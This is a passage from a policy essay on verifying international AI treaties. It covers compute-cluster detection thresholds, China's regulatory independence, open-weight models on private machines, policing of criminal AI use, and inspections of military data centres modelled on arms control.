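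Governments also have to decide how much certainty to demand from verification. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, for instance that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that treaties will have to cover military secrets. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, concludes from the history of nuclear arms control that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. They can both be right, because engineers should design for a determined cheat, but a government deciding whether to sign needs only enough chance of detection to deter cheating, and a treaty with some uncertainty may still be safer than none.

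Rivals could develop verification tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification research as one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation. Panda proposes an exchange between experts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

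None of this shows whether a rival state's regulator is doing its job. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. It notes that objections about sovereignty may block an agreement before technical limits do.

### Does China need an independent regulator?

Some treaty proposals assume that every country can have a regulator free of political control. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that national AI regulators have "adequate independence from political decision-making" and the power to stop training runs or dissolve companies.

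Sceptics doubt that China could have such a body. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party and to a government that wants its AI companies to succeed, and local officials gain when companies in their area grow. During the anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. They stopped only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Officials in a poor province could protect a promising AI company in the same way.

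Others reply that a regulator can be reliable without being independent, if it is competent and outsiders can check it. China's nuclear safety regulator sits inside a ministry, yet expert teams organised by the IAEA judged it effective in 2010 and 2016. The IAEA also applies safeguards at some Chinese civilian plants.

The smog campaign offers more direct evidence for this view. In 2022, the economists Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu published a study of Chinese cities that had switched to automatic air monitors on different dates. Reported levels of PM10, a common kind of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately after the switch and stayed higher, although the air had not become dirtier. Local officials could no longer control the figures, even though they were no more independent than before.

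It seems better for a treaty to ask for measurement than for regulators to be independent. Measurement is easier for China to accept than a change in how it governs itself. The United States could also find a demand for independence awkward, because President Trump ordered its independent agencies in February 2025 to submit their major regulations to the White House for review. A treaty could require each regulator to have a certain number of engineers, legal powers over companies, and instruments that foreign inspectors can read.

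This approach has two limits. First, existing instruments can count chips and measure electricity but reveal little about what the chips are computing, so for now a foreign government would still have to trust much of what a regulator reports. Second, automatic monitors worked in China because the central government wanted accurate figures. If the Chinese or US government wanted to hide its own project, a better-equipped domestic regulator would not expose it.

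### Downloaded models on private machines

If the hospital attacker owned the chips, no operator would have a customer file and no developer would see the requests. Neither O nor the fallback regulators would have anything to monitor.

Regulators can still act before and after a model is released. Before release, D can require its developer to test an open-weight model for hacking skills, and can object to releasing it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many are free to download, and even Scher and colleagues accept in their draft treaty that nobody can stop people from using them. The treaty is meant only to prevent large-scale retraining, above 10²³ operations.

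Sellers of chips also keep records, and large clusters can be identified by their buildings and power supply. The MIRI draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. That threshold is roughly a fiftieth of the limit in the November rule on remote access. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, which shows that sites of this size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size.

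On the earlier assumptions, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, well over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. So even a good search from outside could miss somewhat smaller sites that can train powerful models. Finding those sites depends on the host state's own inspectors, its sales records and people who come forward.

Size limits also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, training that now takes 16 H100s would take less than one. They propose restricting research into better training methods, though they call this controversial and "normally a bad idea". Without such restrictions, regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues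 doubt that this is possible and are certain that it is undesirable.

A hundred H100s would exceed the draft's limit, so the hospital attacker would have to use a declared facility with inspectors in it. Even a regime strict enough to count every small cluster in the world could still miss the attack on T's hospitals, because the inspectors would be looking for prohibited training and the attacker is only running a finished model. The draft's commentary says that detecting the creation of a new AI is much easier than detecting the dangerous use of an existing one.

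The rest is mostly police work. In February 2024, police from ten countries, led by Britain, took over the website of LockBit, a criminal group that had locked the computers of hospitals and many other victims. They seized 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. The group used servers and payment channels that investigators could trace, so the police did not need the help of a regulated AI company. LockBit was back online within days, though much weakened. Regulators can help such investigations by testing seized models and sharing what they know about a model's abilities, but coverage of this segment, in the earlier formula, will stay low.

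### Projects that governments run themselves

A regulator is unlikely to be able to supervise its own country's army or intelligence service. Trager's certification scheme exempts both. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI weapons as barely verifiable today and expect only limited improvement after five years of serious work. Governments guard such projects closely, and the devices are often small and mobile, unlike a data centre.

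Inspectors can do more at a fixed site, even if they have to stay outside. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, each side could keep inspectors at the gates of a designated factory in the other country for up to 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and in some cases X-ray them, but they could not go inside the factory. Inspectors at the gate of a military data centre could similarly count the chips that enter and leave.

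Counting the chips at a site would show the most computing it could do. Suppose a military data centre has 5,000 H100s. At full speed, they could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, less than half of President Biden's old threshold. They could exceed it in a year, so a rival would want the count repeated. The count would not show whether the chips were being used to train a model, plan logistics or attack hospitals.

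The MIRI draft allows sensitive sites to have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, though its commentary acknowledges that other members might consider this unfair. It also relies on whistleblowers, who could report to the technical body or another government. Member states would offer them and their families asylum. Whistleblowing may be the best chance of discovering a secret state project, but it depends on someone being willing to take the risk, and governments cannot plan when that will happen.

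Even Brazil and Argentina have not found a simple way to monitor military projects. Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and inspectors cannot routinely check fuel aboard a vessel whose movements are secret. The two countries' agreement with the IAEA permits nuclear fuel to be used in submarines under special procedures, which Brazil began negotiating in 2022, after three decades of mutual inspections.
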